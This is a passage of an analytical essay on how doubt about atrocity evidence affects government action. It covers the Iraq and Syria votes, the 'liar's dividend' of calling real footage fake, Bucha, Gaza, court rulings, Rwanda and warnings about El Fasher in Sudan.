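Secrecy may also have made the Belgian precedent more damaging. According to *A View of the Holocaust*, British codebreakers were reading German police messages about mass shootings by the summer of 1941. Churchill spoke of "a crime without a name" that August, but identified the victims as Russian patriots. The government had good reason to protect its codebreaking, and otherwise kept the information secret. The intercepts were the Germans' own words, like the soldiers' diaries of 1915, so memories of false refugee stories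 gave no reason to doubt them. But the public had to judge from the accounts of refugees, exile governments and Jewish organisations, the kind of testimony that the previous war had discredited.

Reporting became more difficult after the Allies confirmed the reports, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Why UK goverment and press failed to report the atrocities*. This is the best evidence that disbelief was not the main problem, because coverage should have increased if the press had been waiting for confirmation. The confirmation came on 17 December 1942, when the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, read a declaration to the Commons that Germany was carrying out its intention to exterminate Europe's Jews. The article counts 45 reports about Auschwitz that reached the West between November 1942 and mid-June 1944, but the British press failed to cover the genocide there.

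The Belgian precedent probably delayed belief in 1942 and gave reluctant officials a respectable reason for caution. It is a poor explanation for the limited coverage and action in the years that followed. The scale of the murder would have been hard to believe even without the Bryce Report.

### The Iraq weapons claims

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US and British governments told the public that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. The House of Commons approved the war by 412 votes to 149. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of either.

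After Iraq, people disagreed about whom to trust less. In the 2013 debate on Syria, Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary in 2003, called Iraq "an egregious intelligence failure". Another MP replied that it was a political failure, because Tony Blair had described limited and patchy intelligence as extensive and authoritative. MPs had reason to doubt the agencies' next assessment if the agencies had been wrong, but if Blair had exaggerated, they had more reason to read it themselves than to reject it.

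Before asking MPs to vote, David Cameron's government published the Joint Intelligence Committee's main judgements on the chemical attack near Damascus and a summary of its own legal advice, as if it expected MPs to want to read them.

### The Commons vote of 29 August 2013

Cameron asked MPs to agree that military action against Syria might be necessary, and promised a second vote before any British strike. They rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). They also voted 332 to 220 against a Labour amendment that demanded "compelling evidence" of the Syrian government's guilt but did not rule out force.

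Hansard's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), the official record of the debate, contains speeches by about 60 backbenchers. On a rough count, well over half of them mentioned Iraq or the decisions of 2003, but only about 15 questioned whether the evidence showed that the Syrian government was responsible. The gap is large, though some speeches are hard to classify.

The speakers doubted the claim about who had used the gas, which the videos of the victims couldn't prove. None of them argued that the videos were fake. David Davis, a Conservative, thought the Syrian government was most probably guilty on one reading of the evidence, but he also raised the possibility of a rogue army unit, or of rebels trying to draw in the West. He warned against being "conned into a war". Julian Lewis, another Conservative, asked for the secret intelligence to be shown to members of Parliament's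 intelligence committee, who had clearance to see it. His request was reasonable discounting, because the British government could have answered it with evidence.

Other doubts were harder to answer. One MP said that after Iraq many members had privately vowed to "never again believe one single solitary assurance given by any Prime Minister". Some sceptics were also less demanding about evidence that implicated the rebels. Kate Hoey and Diane Abbott cited Carla Del Ponte, a UN investigator who had said in May that rebels appeared to have used sarin. Her commission had responded within a day that it had reached no conclusive findings.

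Many more MPs wanted to know what missile strikes would achieve. Straw thought the Syrian government was probably responsible, but said that Iraq had raised the bar for military action and that the purpose of the strikes was unclear. Peter Lilley had no doubt about the facts and feared that Britain would be drawn further into the war. Edward Leigh said he would never vote for war against Syria.

Iraq mattered to these MPs both as a case of false intelligence and as a war that had gone badly. In the model, false intelligence lowers the weight of new evidence, while a disastrous war raises the threshold for action. Members often cited Afghanistan alongside Iraq, although no false claim about weapons had led Britain into Afghanistan. This suggests that fear of another failed war mattered in its own right.

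The committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was guilty. John McDonnell objected that this was not good enough when military action might cost lives and inflame the region. He could have accepted the committee's estimate and still opposed the strikes.

Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016), in *Precedents, parliaments, and foreign policy*, agree that the memory of Iraq contributed to the defeat, but they also blame party divisions and poor management. Thirty Conservatives voted against the government, and only 31 of the 57 Liberal Democrats, its coalition partners, voted for it. Cameron recalled Parliament in a hurry, and his party managers started trying to win over doubters too late. Strong (2015), in *Interpreting the Syria vote*, also distinguishes winning the argument from winning the vote.

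If seven MPs had switched sides, the motion would have passed by 279 votes to 278. Distrust left over from Iraq may therefore have decided the result, but slightly better party management might also have changed it. The definition of decision paralysis covers only MPs who would have supported strikes if they had trusted the evidence, which excludes Leigh and probably Straw.

A later decision suggests that the memory of Iraq constrains a government mainly when it asks Parliament first. In April 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes in Syria very similar to those MPs had blocked. She held no prior vote, and the Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war?* concludes that she faced few consequences for this.

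### Obama's turn to Congress

Two days after the British vote, President Obama announced that he would ask Congress to authorise strikes. He said he was confident in his government's case without waiting for the UN inspectors, so doubt about the evidence was not his stated reason. Strong links the postponement of US action to the loss of Obama's main ally. If that is right, distrust over Iraq affected the US decision partly through the British vote.

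In a CNN poll that September, about eight in ten Americans believed that the Syrian government had gassed its own people, but a clear majority did not want Congress to authorise a strike. Congress never held a final vote, because Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under a plan that the United States and Russia negotiated. Nobody knows whether Congress would have approved the strikes, or how many members would have voted no because they distrusted the intelligence.

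### Fabrication by anonymous accounts

People can identify a government that misled them and judge it on its record. Critics can hold the 2003 claims against later British and American governments, and those governments can try to win back trust by publishing more evidence. But an anonymous account that posts fake evidence of a massacre can disappear, and distrust then tends to fall on people who resemble the forger, such as residents with new accounts and few followers.

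Suppose 100 unknown accounts post footage from a besieged city. Ninety belong to residents who each post one genuine clip, and ten belong to forgers who each post 30 fakes. Only 90 of the 390 clips are real, so officials who can't tell the accounts apart should give each clip about a 23% chance of being real, even though nine in ten of the people posting are honest. This discount is reasonable, but it still harms the residents. An established local group that had checked the clips could largely avoid the discount, because officials could judge the group on its own record.

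Experiments suggest that warnings about fakes can make people doubt real material too. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a political deepfake was more likely to leave British viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and that the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. In 2022 John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos and no better at spotting fake ones. Emma Hoes and colleagues reported in 2024 that common measures against misinformation reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

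AI labels may have a similar effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, cites research by Toff and Simon in which people trusted news less when it was labeled as AI-generated. This is only indirect evidence about fakes, because people were reacting to a label, not to discovering that they had been deceived.

These experiments tested ordinary people over short periods, mostly with political or general news. None tested how officials, who have more time and other sources, judge atrocity footage. The experiments make it plausible that mass fabrication lowers trust in real footage, but not that it has changed a decision about intervention.

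Distrust of governments and distrust of footage may be most damaging together. In 2013 Cameron knew many people would not take secret intelligence on trust, so he pointed to eyewitnesses, thousands of social media reports and at least 95 videos that anyone could watch. A prime minister making the same case now would face voters who remember Iraq and have reason to doubt the videos.

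## Real footage dismissed as fake

In 2017 Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report on his government's abuses by saying "You can forge anything these days". Perpetrators have long denied atrocities, but now that AI can produce convincing video, they can more plausibly claim that genuine footage is fake.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, reason roughly as follows:

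1. An accuser has genuine video or audio of someone's wrongdoing.
2. The public has learned that people can fake video and audio convincingly.
3. That knowledge makes people sceptical of recordings in general, including authentic ones.
4. The accused person calls the recording a fake, and a sceptical public finds this more believable than it once would have.
5. The accused person therefore escapes some or all of the blame.

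They concluded that the dividend grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds. They expected it to be largest among people who would rather not believe the evidence, because deepfakes give them an excuse to reject it.

The third step has some experimental support, since warnings about deepfakes made people doubt genuine political videos. The fourth step is less certain because people also know that guilty people lie.

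An official who reasons with likelihood ratios should hardly react to a bare denial. If a government would deny a massacre 99% of the time when innocent and 95% when guilty, its denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.96, which lowers an 86% probability of atrocity by about half a percentage point. The liar's dividend depends on people reacting more strongly than that, perhaps because the denial makes them think about fakes when they otherwise wouldn't have.

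Besides calling footage fake, perpetrators and their supporters can discredit it by demanding proof that nobody in the victims' position could supply. They can also circulate a poor fake, so that when fact-checkers expose it, people doubt the genuine evidence too.

### Experiments with politicians' scandals

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran the first experiments on the liar's dividend, five surveys of 15,287 US adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The researchers then showed many of them an invented statement in which the politician called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

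False claims of misinformation helped politicians when the evidence of a scandal was text. In the first survey, about 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a false claim that the story was misinformation.

The claims mostly failed against video. Two of the surveys used video, which gave four comparisons between a deepfake claim and silence. The claim helped in only one, in November 2022, when the politician blamed opponents. That survey came just after the US midterm elections, so partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. Participants had also heard more about deepfakes than those in the first survey.

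In another of the surveys, politicians who called a written story misinformation earned slightly more support than those who apologised, but not significantly more than those who simply denied it. This suggests that the word "misinformation" added little, and that politicians may have gained nearly as much from lying before deepfakes were known.

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel suspected that Schiff and her colleagues had underestimated the effect on video, partly because participants were already somewhat familiar with about half of the clips. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, most of them students in Germany, a genuine clip of one of two US politicians slurring words in a speech. Participants read that the politician was allegedly drunk, then saw either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology.

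Politicians who claimed the video was a deepfake scored about 4.2 out of 7 for leadership ability, against 3.0 for those who apologised. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think the video was manipulated. Doubt was common even without that claim. After an apology, one politician's clip scored 4.09 for manipulation, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided".

The comparison with an apology probably accounts for much of the gap in leadership scores. Apologising for being drunk at work admits a failing that bears directly on leadership, so a politician who said nothing would probably have scored higher than one who apologised. The statistics also support this explanation. Only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gap, about a sixth, came through participants' doubts about the video. The full gap is also roughly one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary),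 about five times the gain that Schiff and her colleagues found for text.

Surveys by Schiff and her colleagues give some evidence against this interpretation. Claims of misinformation worked better than an apology, but an apology worked better than silence, so apologising did not seem to hurt. However, an apology can repair the damage from an offensive remark in a way that it can't for drunkenness at work. Grohmann and colleagues recommend adding a group that sees no response. Until someone does this, their experiment is good evidence that a false deepfake claim can make people doubt a genuine video, but weak evidence about how much the liar gains.

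None of these experiments dealt with atrocities or tested officials. A politician's scandal may depend on a single clip, whereas a massacre usually also leaves patients, witnesses and graves. The results are therefore most relevant when the evidence is a single clip from a closed region and the audience can't check it, as with members of a parliament who lack access to classified files.

### Two claims of fakery in Sudan

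Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined how people reacted to claims of fakery during Sudan's war. In July 2023 a politician, Mubarak Ardol, said that an authentic leaked recording of his conversation with other political figures was AI-generated. Mohamed classified about 100 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post and found that 91.4% distrusted the post and 1.9% believed it. Many commenters argued that AI couldn't yet imitate overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but weakens as generators improve.

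Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army said that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the rival commander known as Hemedti, was dead and that videos of him alive were AI-generated. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour. Just over half believed it was real, and the other 47.4% rejected it or were unsure.

Mohamed's explanation is motivated reasoning, which means people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Ardol was asking people who already distrusted him to excuse him. The rumour about Hemedti appealed to people who wanted him dead or hoped his death would end the war.

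Mohamed found that when an AI-generated recording seemed to show the army's leader planning to put soldiers in civilian homes, some commenters accepted it as real and defended the plan. A perpetrator's supporters may therefore not need a denial.

The comments on Ardol's post were the most popular replies, not a representative sample. The survey also can't show how many people would have doubted the Hemedti video without the rumour. Still, the contrast between the two cases is large enough to suggest that a claim of fakery mainly persuades people who want to believe it.

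### Bucha

Russian troops withdrew from Bucha, a town near Kyiv, at the end of March 2022. Over the following days, people filmed bodies lying along Yablunska Street. On 3 April Russia's defence ministry called the footage staged. The ministry and pro-Russian accounts gave reasons, which investigators could check:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The bodies appeared only after Russian troops had left. | Satellite images showed dark shapes in matching positions on the street by 11 March, during the occupation. |
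| The bodies weren't stiff, so the people had not been dead for days. | Stiffness usually passes within a few days of death, so people killed weeks earlier would not be stiff. |
| One "corpse" moved an arm in a video filmed from a car. | A slower, clearer copy showed a mark on the windscreen distorting the picture. |

The satellite images were the best rebuttal. A commercial company had taken them weeks before anyone disputed the deaths, and the New York Times published its comparison a day after the ministry's denial. Staging the scene would have meant placing bodies in a street that Russian troops controlled. The images didn't show who had killed each person, but witnesses, exhumed bodies and phone records later helped investigators establish that. In December 2022 the UN human rights office reported that it had documented the unlawful killing of 73 civilians in Bucha and was still checking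 105 more.

Russia's denial did not stop governments that already opposed the invasion from responding. The United States announced new sanctions on 6 April, and the European Union adopted a ban on Russian coal two days later. On 7 April the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions.

In early March, 141 countries had voted to condemn the invasion. The denial may not explain the fall from 141 to 93, because suspension was a harsher measure and Russia had warned governments that it would regard even an abstention as unfriendly. Brazil said it abstained because the UN's investigators should finish first. India condemned the killings at the Security Council, without naming a perpetrator, and supported an independent investigation. It then abstained and bought far more Russian oil in the following months. Doubt about who was responsible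 may have been sincere, but it also suited governments that had other reasons not to confront Russia.

### Saeed Ismail and the demand for proof

In May 2025 Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old man displaced from northern Gaza, posted a photograph of himself online and asked for money to feed his family. A pseudonymous account with more than 20,000 followers on the social network Bluesky suggested that he was AI-generated because the blanket in the photograph had the non-words "pealistic" and "spfcation" on it. Many people believed the accusation.

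*The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) describes how Ismail tried to refute the accusation. He posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, which his mother had bought at a market before the war, but the accusations continued. He then gave the news site Gizmodo his identity card and showed his room and the view from its window on a video call. The fundraising platform GoFundMe had also verified his campaign. The accuser deleted the claim but remained sceptical and declined to give Gizmodo a real name.

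The garbled text on the blanket was weak evidence that the footage was fake. Such text is common in AI images, but also on cheap textiles, where manufacturers often use English as decoration. The accuser explained the mistake well. People whose feeds are half synthetic come to assume that half of everything is synthetic, so they apply the false-clip rate of one place to another where it may be much lower.

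Ismail was asking for help, not documenting a crime, but people who film atrocities face similar demands, and some die before anyone questions their footage.

People accused of abuses can call a clip fake with far less work than it takes to prove it real. Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* warns that the people with the least power are often, unjustly, the least believed. If they have to prove that every clip is real, they have less time to document further abuses.

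An official may ask for the original file in good faith, because it would help establish what happened. An official who does so should accept a substitute, such as satellite images or a second clip, when the original is unavailable.

### Poor fakes and a mistaken detector

In April 2024 someone used AI to alter a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza so that he appeared to have a third leg. People then shared it as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that the investigator Tal Hagin traced the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

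Nobody has identified who altered the photograph, so it isn't clear whether the extra leg was added on purpose or appeared by accident when the picture was sharpened. A saboteur would have had good reason to leave the mistake in, because the picture would have been useful to them only if people noticed it was fake.

A fake made to condemn a perpetrator can also help the perpetrator dismiss real evidence. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran to illustrate the Iranian government's real killing of protesters in January. Alimardani and Rigot argue that after fact-checkers exposed the image, Iran's government could use it to support the claim that all evidence of the killings was suspect.

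Detection software can lead people to dismiss a real image as fake. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli government published photographs of burnt bodies, including one that it said showed a baby. Someone ran that photograph through a free online detector, which labelled it AI-generated, and a screenshot of the result spread widely. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, examined the photograph and found no sign that AI had made it. An image with a dog in place of the body also circulated, and people claimed that it was the original.

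As with Netanyahu's café video, people treated a detector's false positive as expert evidence, and the altered image with the dog seemed to confirm the result. People can also fake the expert evidence. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) discusses an image that purported to be a heatmap analysis of a photograph taken in Iran. A coloured map of supposedly suspicious areas looks technical, and few viewers could tell whether software produced it.

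People with good reasons to distrust a source also wrongly dismiss its footage as fake. In May 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid group backed by the United States and Israel, released footage of Palestinians cheering at one of its food distribution sites. Many people called it AI-generated, but Farid found no evidence of that. Alimardani and Rigot consider the footage real but deceptively framed, because people were going hungry and Israeli restrictions had cut off other supplies. Calling it fake drew attention away from the framing and gave the group an accusation it could easily rebut.

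### Who the denials are meant to persuade

A government can punish its own citizens for contradicting its denials. In March 2022, Russia made it a crime to spread what it considers false information about its army. That December, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for a broadcast about Bucha. Under such a law, citizens can learn from the official denial what is safe to repeat, whether or not they believe it.

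Most of the Gaza accusations reached foreign publics, and private individuals made many of them. Iranian opposition accounts also wrongly dismissed as fake a photograph of children's graves in the Iranian city of Minab in 2026. Chesney and Citron thought capable intelligence agencies were well placed to judge a fake, and that deepfakes would influence governments mainly through public opinion. Denials of real footage could work the same way, by reducing the pressure on ministers to respond to a massacre that their voters doubt. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for an atrocity.

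Allied governments may be the easiest audience for claims that real footage is fake, because they already have a reason to keep supporting the accused. A denial gives them something to cite when journalists or legislators ask why they have not acted. The Rapid Support Forces and their allies have also disputed evidence from Sudan.

No known case shows that calling genuine atrocity footage fake changed another government's decision. The clearest political consequence of a deepfake accusation comes from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months after falling ill. A New Year video released to reassure the public looked strange, and opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, in January 2019, soldiers attempted a coup but failed. The accusation may have encouraged them, but Bongo's long absence had already raised doubts about his health.

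The lack of a known case in which a denial changed a government's decision is only weak evidence that denials have no effect, because governments seldom publish the discussions in which they decided to do nothing. In the known cases of denial, governments mostly behaved as their existing interests would predict. This suggests that denial more often provides an excuse for inaction than causes it.

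### Denials in court

Courts offer better evidence because judges publish their reasons. In a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia, the European Court of Human Rights considered a photograph that placed a Russian soldier near the site of artillery attacks in 2014. The photograph existed in two versions, one of them edited to remove the number on a tank, and Russia cited this and other signs of "potential fakery". The soldier had replaced the picture on his own profile with the edited version. The court ruled in 2022 that pointing to potential fakery fell well short of showing that the photograph was fabricated.

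According to Just Security, researchers on TRUE, a project that studies trust in user-generated evidence, reviewed international and domestic cases and found relatively few in which a party suggested that footage was AI-generated. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* reports that in proceedings over mass atrocities, the project's researchers had not yet seen parties use the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real footage as fake. They thought that this might become popular as deepfakes of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza spread.

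Dashti (2026) notes in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* that the International Criminal Court (ICC) has not yet ruled on a deepfake objection. Yvonne McDermott, Anne Hausknecht and Alice Liefgreen interviewed 12 ICC judges, who did not expect deepfakes to make it easier to exclude genuine evidence. One judge said a lawyer would need a reasonable basis for alleging tampering.

An objection can help the side that raises it even if the judges reject it. Dashti notes that it can delay a trial and force the other side to pay for experts, original files and laboratory analysis. But a poorly funded defence team may also be unable to afford to test a video that really is suspect. Dashti therefore proposes that anyone who wants extra scrutiny of a file should have to give a specific reason to doubt it, but not to prove that it is fake.

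In the ICC trial of Al Hassan, a member of the Islamist police in Timbuktu, Mali, the defence disputed the authenticity of some videos. The judges accepted them because a witness and a geolocation expert had identified the same places, another expert had examined the metadata, and other authenticated videos showed similar scenes. The judgment came in 2024, about 12 years after the events in the videos.

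## Inaction despite reliable warning

Many people who work on atrocity prevention would expect fabricated footage to make little difference, because they think governments usually know enough about a mass atrocity to act but lack the will. The journalist Samantha Power made the best-known case for this view in *A Problem from Hell* (2002), a history of American responses to genocide. She found that officials in Washington learned a great deal about the killings as they happened, and that no president had ever suffered politically for staying out.

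If Power is right, doubtful footage can't stop most governments from acting, because they would have done nothing even with perfect evidence. The fall of the Sudanese city of El Fasher in October 2025 is a good recent test, because the warnings were early and specific, and fakes about the massacre then spread around the world.

### Why officials don't act on warnings they believe

Alexander George and Jane Holl described the warning-response gap in a 1997 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. They pointed out that an official who takes a warning seriously then has to decide what to do about it, often from unpleasant options, and can postpone that decision by ignoring the warning.

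Researchers and practitioners offer several explanations for why governments fail to act on reliable warnings. The country at risk may matter little to the government that receives the warning. Acting may endanger too many soldiers or do too much damage to relations with a state that backs the killers. Ministers get more warnings than they can deal with, and they may put current crises ahead of possible ones. A warning may also describe a danger without suggesting anything the reader could do about it. Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, in *Warning about War* (2020), treat warnings as attempts to persuade, which can fail because of the messenger or the message as well as the listener. A government that ignored one warning might therefore have responded to a better one.

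The threshold formula used earlier leaves out part of this, because it assumes that acting costs a government something only if there was no atrocity. Confronting an ally that arms the killers damages the alliance even when every accusation is true. Call this unavoidable cost C. Acting now has an expected cost of C + (1 − p) × F, while not acting still costs p × M, so acting is better only when

p > (F + C) / (F + M)

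If F and M are both 10, the threshold is 50% when C is 0, as before, 80% when C is 6, and 95% when C is 9. When C is 12, the threshold is 110%, which no evidence can reach.

A government with a C of 12 is unwilling to act, so fakes don't affect its decision. A government with a C of 9 would act if certain, but a little doubt will stop it. Power in effect claims that C is usually larger than M. But M can change, because it includes the political damage leaders suffer at home for doing nothing. Footage that angers voters can raise M, and doubt about the footage can lower it again.

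### Rwanda, 1994

On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled UN headquarters in New York about an informant who trained militia for the ruling party. The informant had received orders to register the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and said his men could kill up to a thousand of them in 20 minutes. Dallaire planned to seize the militia's weapons, but headquarters refused and told him to take the information to Rwanda's president. The genocide began in April and killed at least half a million people, mostly Tutsi, in about a hundred days.

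Doubt played some part in January. Dallaire's own cable mentioned reservations about the informant's sudden change of heart and the possibility of a trap. Headquarters also feared another disaster like the one in Somalia, where 18 American soldiers had died in a raid three months earlier.

By late April 1994 nobody could seriously doubt the killing in Rwanda, yet the Security Council had voted to cut the peacekeeping force to about 270. US officials believed the reports but avoided calling the killing genocide because they feared the consequences of using the word. A Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May warned that a genocide finding could commit the government "to actually 'do something'". In June a State Department spokeswoman would say only that "acts of genocide" had occurred.

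### Two years of warnings about El Fasher

War broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Hemedti. El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, became the army's last stronghold in Darfur and a refuge for hundreds of thousands of displaced people.

Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab combines satellite images with other remote data and public sources to detect threats to civilians. Its director, Nathaniel Raymond, told Democracy Now! (2025) that the lab warned the UN Security Council in a private meeting in the summer of 2023 that the RSF could besiege El Fasher within months, and that mass killing would follow if the city fell.

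The siege of El Fasher began in spring 2024. That May a backbencher in the British Parliament asked an urgent question about "atrocity risks in El Fasher", and the minister expressed grave concern, according to Parallel Parliament (2024). In June the Security Council adopted a British-drafted resolution calling for de-escalation. On the day of the vote, Raymond told reporters that the city might be "hours and days" from falling, VOA reported, but it held out for another 16 months.

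Officials could reasonably have recorded that as a false alarm. Raymond gave MPs a different explanation in June 2026, recorded in the International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026). He said a confidential source had told the lab that the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the RSF's main backer, ordered the RSF to pause when the resolution passed. Satellite images showed RSF vehicles halting at about the same time, and tens of thousands of people fled the city. The assault resumed once it was clear nobody would enforce the resolution. The claim about the order rests on one unnamed source, and the UAE denies supporting the RSF. If his account is right, though, the warning looked like a false alarm because it had briefly helped to halt the assault.

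In September 2024, a memo by the campaign group Avaaz (2024) tracked specific indicators, such as RSF movement along the road to Zamzam, a huge displacement camp south of El Fasher. *Statement from President Joe Biden on Sudan* (Biden, 2024), issued the same month, described the siege as having become "a full-on assault". The RSF overran Zamzam in April 2025. On 26 September 2025, Raymond's lab told a British diplomat at the UN that El Fasher was about to fall, and drafted a cable for the diplomat to send to London. Raymond believes the diplomat sent it but doesn't know. El Fasher fell on 26 October.

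These warnings relied on satellite images, troop movements and location data from RSF fighters' phones. Nobody could have faked any of this with a video generator, and none of the officials who gave evidence in June 2026 suggested that anyone had faked it.

In 1994, US officials avoided calling the killings in Rwanda genocide because they feared the word would force them to act. The Biden administration applied the word to the RSF's killings in Sudan in January 2025, and the Trump administration repeated it in April, according to Medill's *Trump administration says killings in Sudan are genocide* (2025). El Fasher still fell six months later. The Nation (2025) reports that State Department officials tried to intervene, but neither White House gave them the top-level support needed to stem the flow of weapons from American allies.

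### The choice in London

In October 2024, a year before the city fell, Foreign Office officials wrote an internal paper on protecting Sudanese civilians. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact, Britain's aid watchdog, describes it in ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan*. It had four options:

1. Set up an international protection mechanism.
2. Support protection work led by local people.
3. Work on accountability and engage with the armed groups.
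4. Add protection to existing humanitarian aid.

The Foreign Office chose the fourth option, which the watchdog called the least ambitious. It included an extra £10 million for the Red Cross, partly for protection. Officials told the watchdog that they saw the value of local protection work but that the Sudan team was already overstretched, and they did not cite doubt about the danger.

Baroness Chapman, the minister for Africa, told the MPs' committee that she couldn't remember a submission on Sudan where ministers had not taken the most ambitious option. She had held the Africa post only since September 2025, after the decision was made. She also asked whether the paper had ever reached ministers, and nobody at the hearing could tell her.

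Britain also worked with Sierra Leone to draft a second Security Council resolution on protecting civilians. In November 2024, 14 of the 15 members supported it, but Russia vetoed it, and more evidence would not have prevented the veto.

Witnesses disagreed about why Britain did not do more. Raymond blamed the UAE, a close security and trading partner of Britain's. He said that in May 2024 he had shown the Foreign Office phone data linking RSF commanders' bases to Abu Dhabi. According to him, officials said the UAE was threatening Britain and asked the lab to publish the data. Raymond took this as a request for political cover. He did not want to reveal how the lab tracked the phones, so it published evidence about weapons instead.

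Kate Ferguson of Protection Approaches, a British charity that works to prevent identity-based violence, agreed that high politics mattered but put more weight on culture inside the Foreign Office. She said officials habitually ask for more evidence in a crisis, and nobody faces consequences for hesitating. She did not think a shortage of money explained the choice of the fourth option.

Both said officials told them to warn only once that the city was falling, and only when they were sure. Such a rule reduces false alarms but delays warnings until most of the milder options are gone. This is the closest case in the record to paralysis by doubt, but the doubt was about a forecast, not fabricated footage.

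Of the usual explanations for inaction, a lack of suggested actions fits El Fasher worst. In 2024 Ferguson and a colleague wrote the development minister, Andrew Mitchell, a list of people to call and suggestions for what to say. The government announced a general election just as they sent it, and Mitchell could no longer do much. Overload fits the early years better. The aid watchdog found that ministers, also facing the fall of Kabul and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, lost interest in Sudan after its 2021 coup. But by mid-2024 Britain had made Sudan a priority for humanitarian aid.

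The explanation with the most support is that Britain held back because of what it could lose by acting. Besides Raymond's testimony, Foreign Office staff told the watchdog that their approach had to accommodate commercial relationships and regional security cooperation. Chapman said she would be surprised if it were as simple as putting the UAE first. She counted about 12 countries "playing games in Sudan" and argued that if Britain publicly named one, it could lose its influence over all of them, including in talks on a civilian government. She and Raymond therefore disagree mainly about which potential loss stopped Britain and whether it should have accepted that loss.

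The evidence about Washington is thinner. Responsible Statecraft cites a Guardian report that the State Department blocked its own intelligence assessments on El Fasher, which could have led to a formal genocide determination and triggered responses under a 2019 law. The Guardian's source said the aim was to protect relations with the UAE. The report relies on that one anonymous source, and the government had already used the word genocide about the RSF. If the report is accurate, the blocking still matters because it suggests officials expected the assessments to be clear and correct.

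### What the world could see after the city fell

RSF fighters filmed much of the evidence themselves. Middle East Eye's *RSF fighters film themselves massacring Sudanese fleeing el-Fasher* describes clips circulating by 27 October, the day after the city fell. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Displacement, detentions, and killings following the RSF takeover of El Fasher* uses verified footage to identify senior commanders at execution sites. Bellingcat analysed more than a dozen videos and located a killing of more than 80 people near the city, according to *Geolocating Darfur Killings of Those Escaping Al Fashir*, The Africanists' repost of the investigation. BBC Verify confirmed a video of dozens of bodies in a university building.

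The fighters' clips, like the German soldiers' diaries in the Bryce Report, are strong evidence because the perpetrators made them. The clips also help to show who was responsible.

Satellites provided evidence outside the fighters' control. Yale's researchers identified at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains in and around the city between 26 October and 28 November, according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025). CounterVortex's *Sudan* reports that 38% of the clusters were no longer visible by late November, which the researchers took as a sign that the RSF was disposing of bodies. A single image taken in December would not have shown those clusters.

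By 30 October Raymond was telling broadcasters, with high confidence, that the RSF was killing at a speed he had not seen since Rwanda. The UN's fact-finding mission did not report until February 2026, when it found "hallmarks of genocide". Newsday reported that Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, told the Security Council that the events had been preventable but "the warnings were not heeded".

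### False images from El Fasher

The city had poor connections and the RSF had detained journalists, so demand for pictures of the massacre far exceeded the supply, and false material filled the gap.

The most-viewed item was a real video of a mother and her three children cowering near armed men. An account on X posted it on 29 October, claiming that it showed the RSF terrorising a family, and it drew almost 13 million views. DW's *How fake content about the Sudan war spreads* (2025) traced it to a TikTok post of 12 September, six weeks before the city fell. The men seemed, from what they said, to be from the army. They asked the woman where she was from and whether she had links to the RSF, and they did not seem to be threatening her.

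A separate clip, this one AI-generated, showed a woman holding a child in a desert trench in front of the shadows of two soldiers. Its creator, Khoubaib Ben Ziou, posted it on 28 October with his watermark and a note that AI had made it. A Syrian influencer with 2.4 million Instagram followers then put both clips in a video pleading for help for El Fasher. The reposted clip no longer had the note but still showed the watermark, so a viewer who looked closely could have found the source in minutes.

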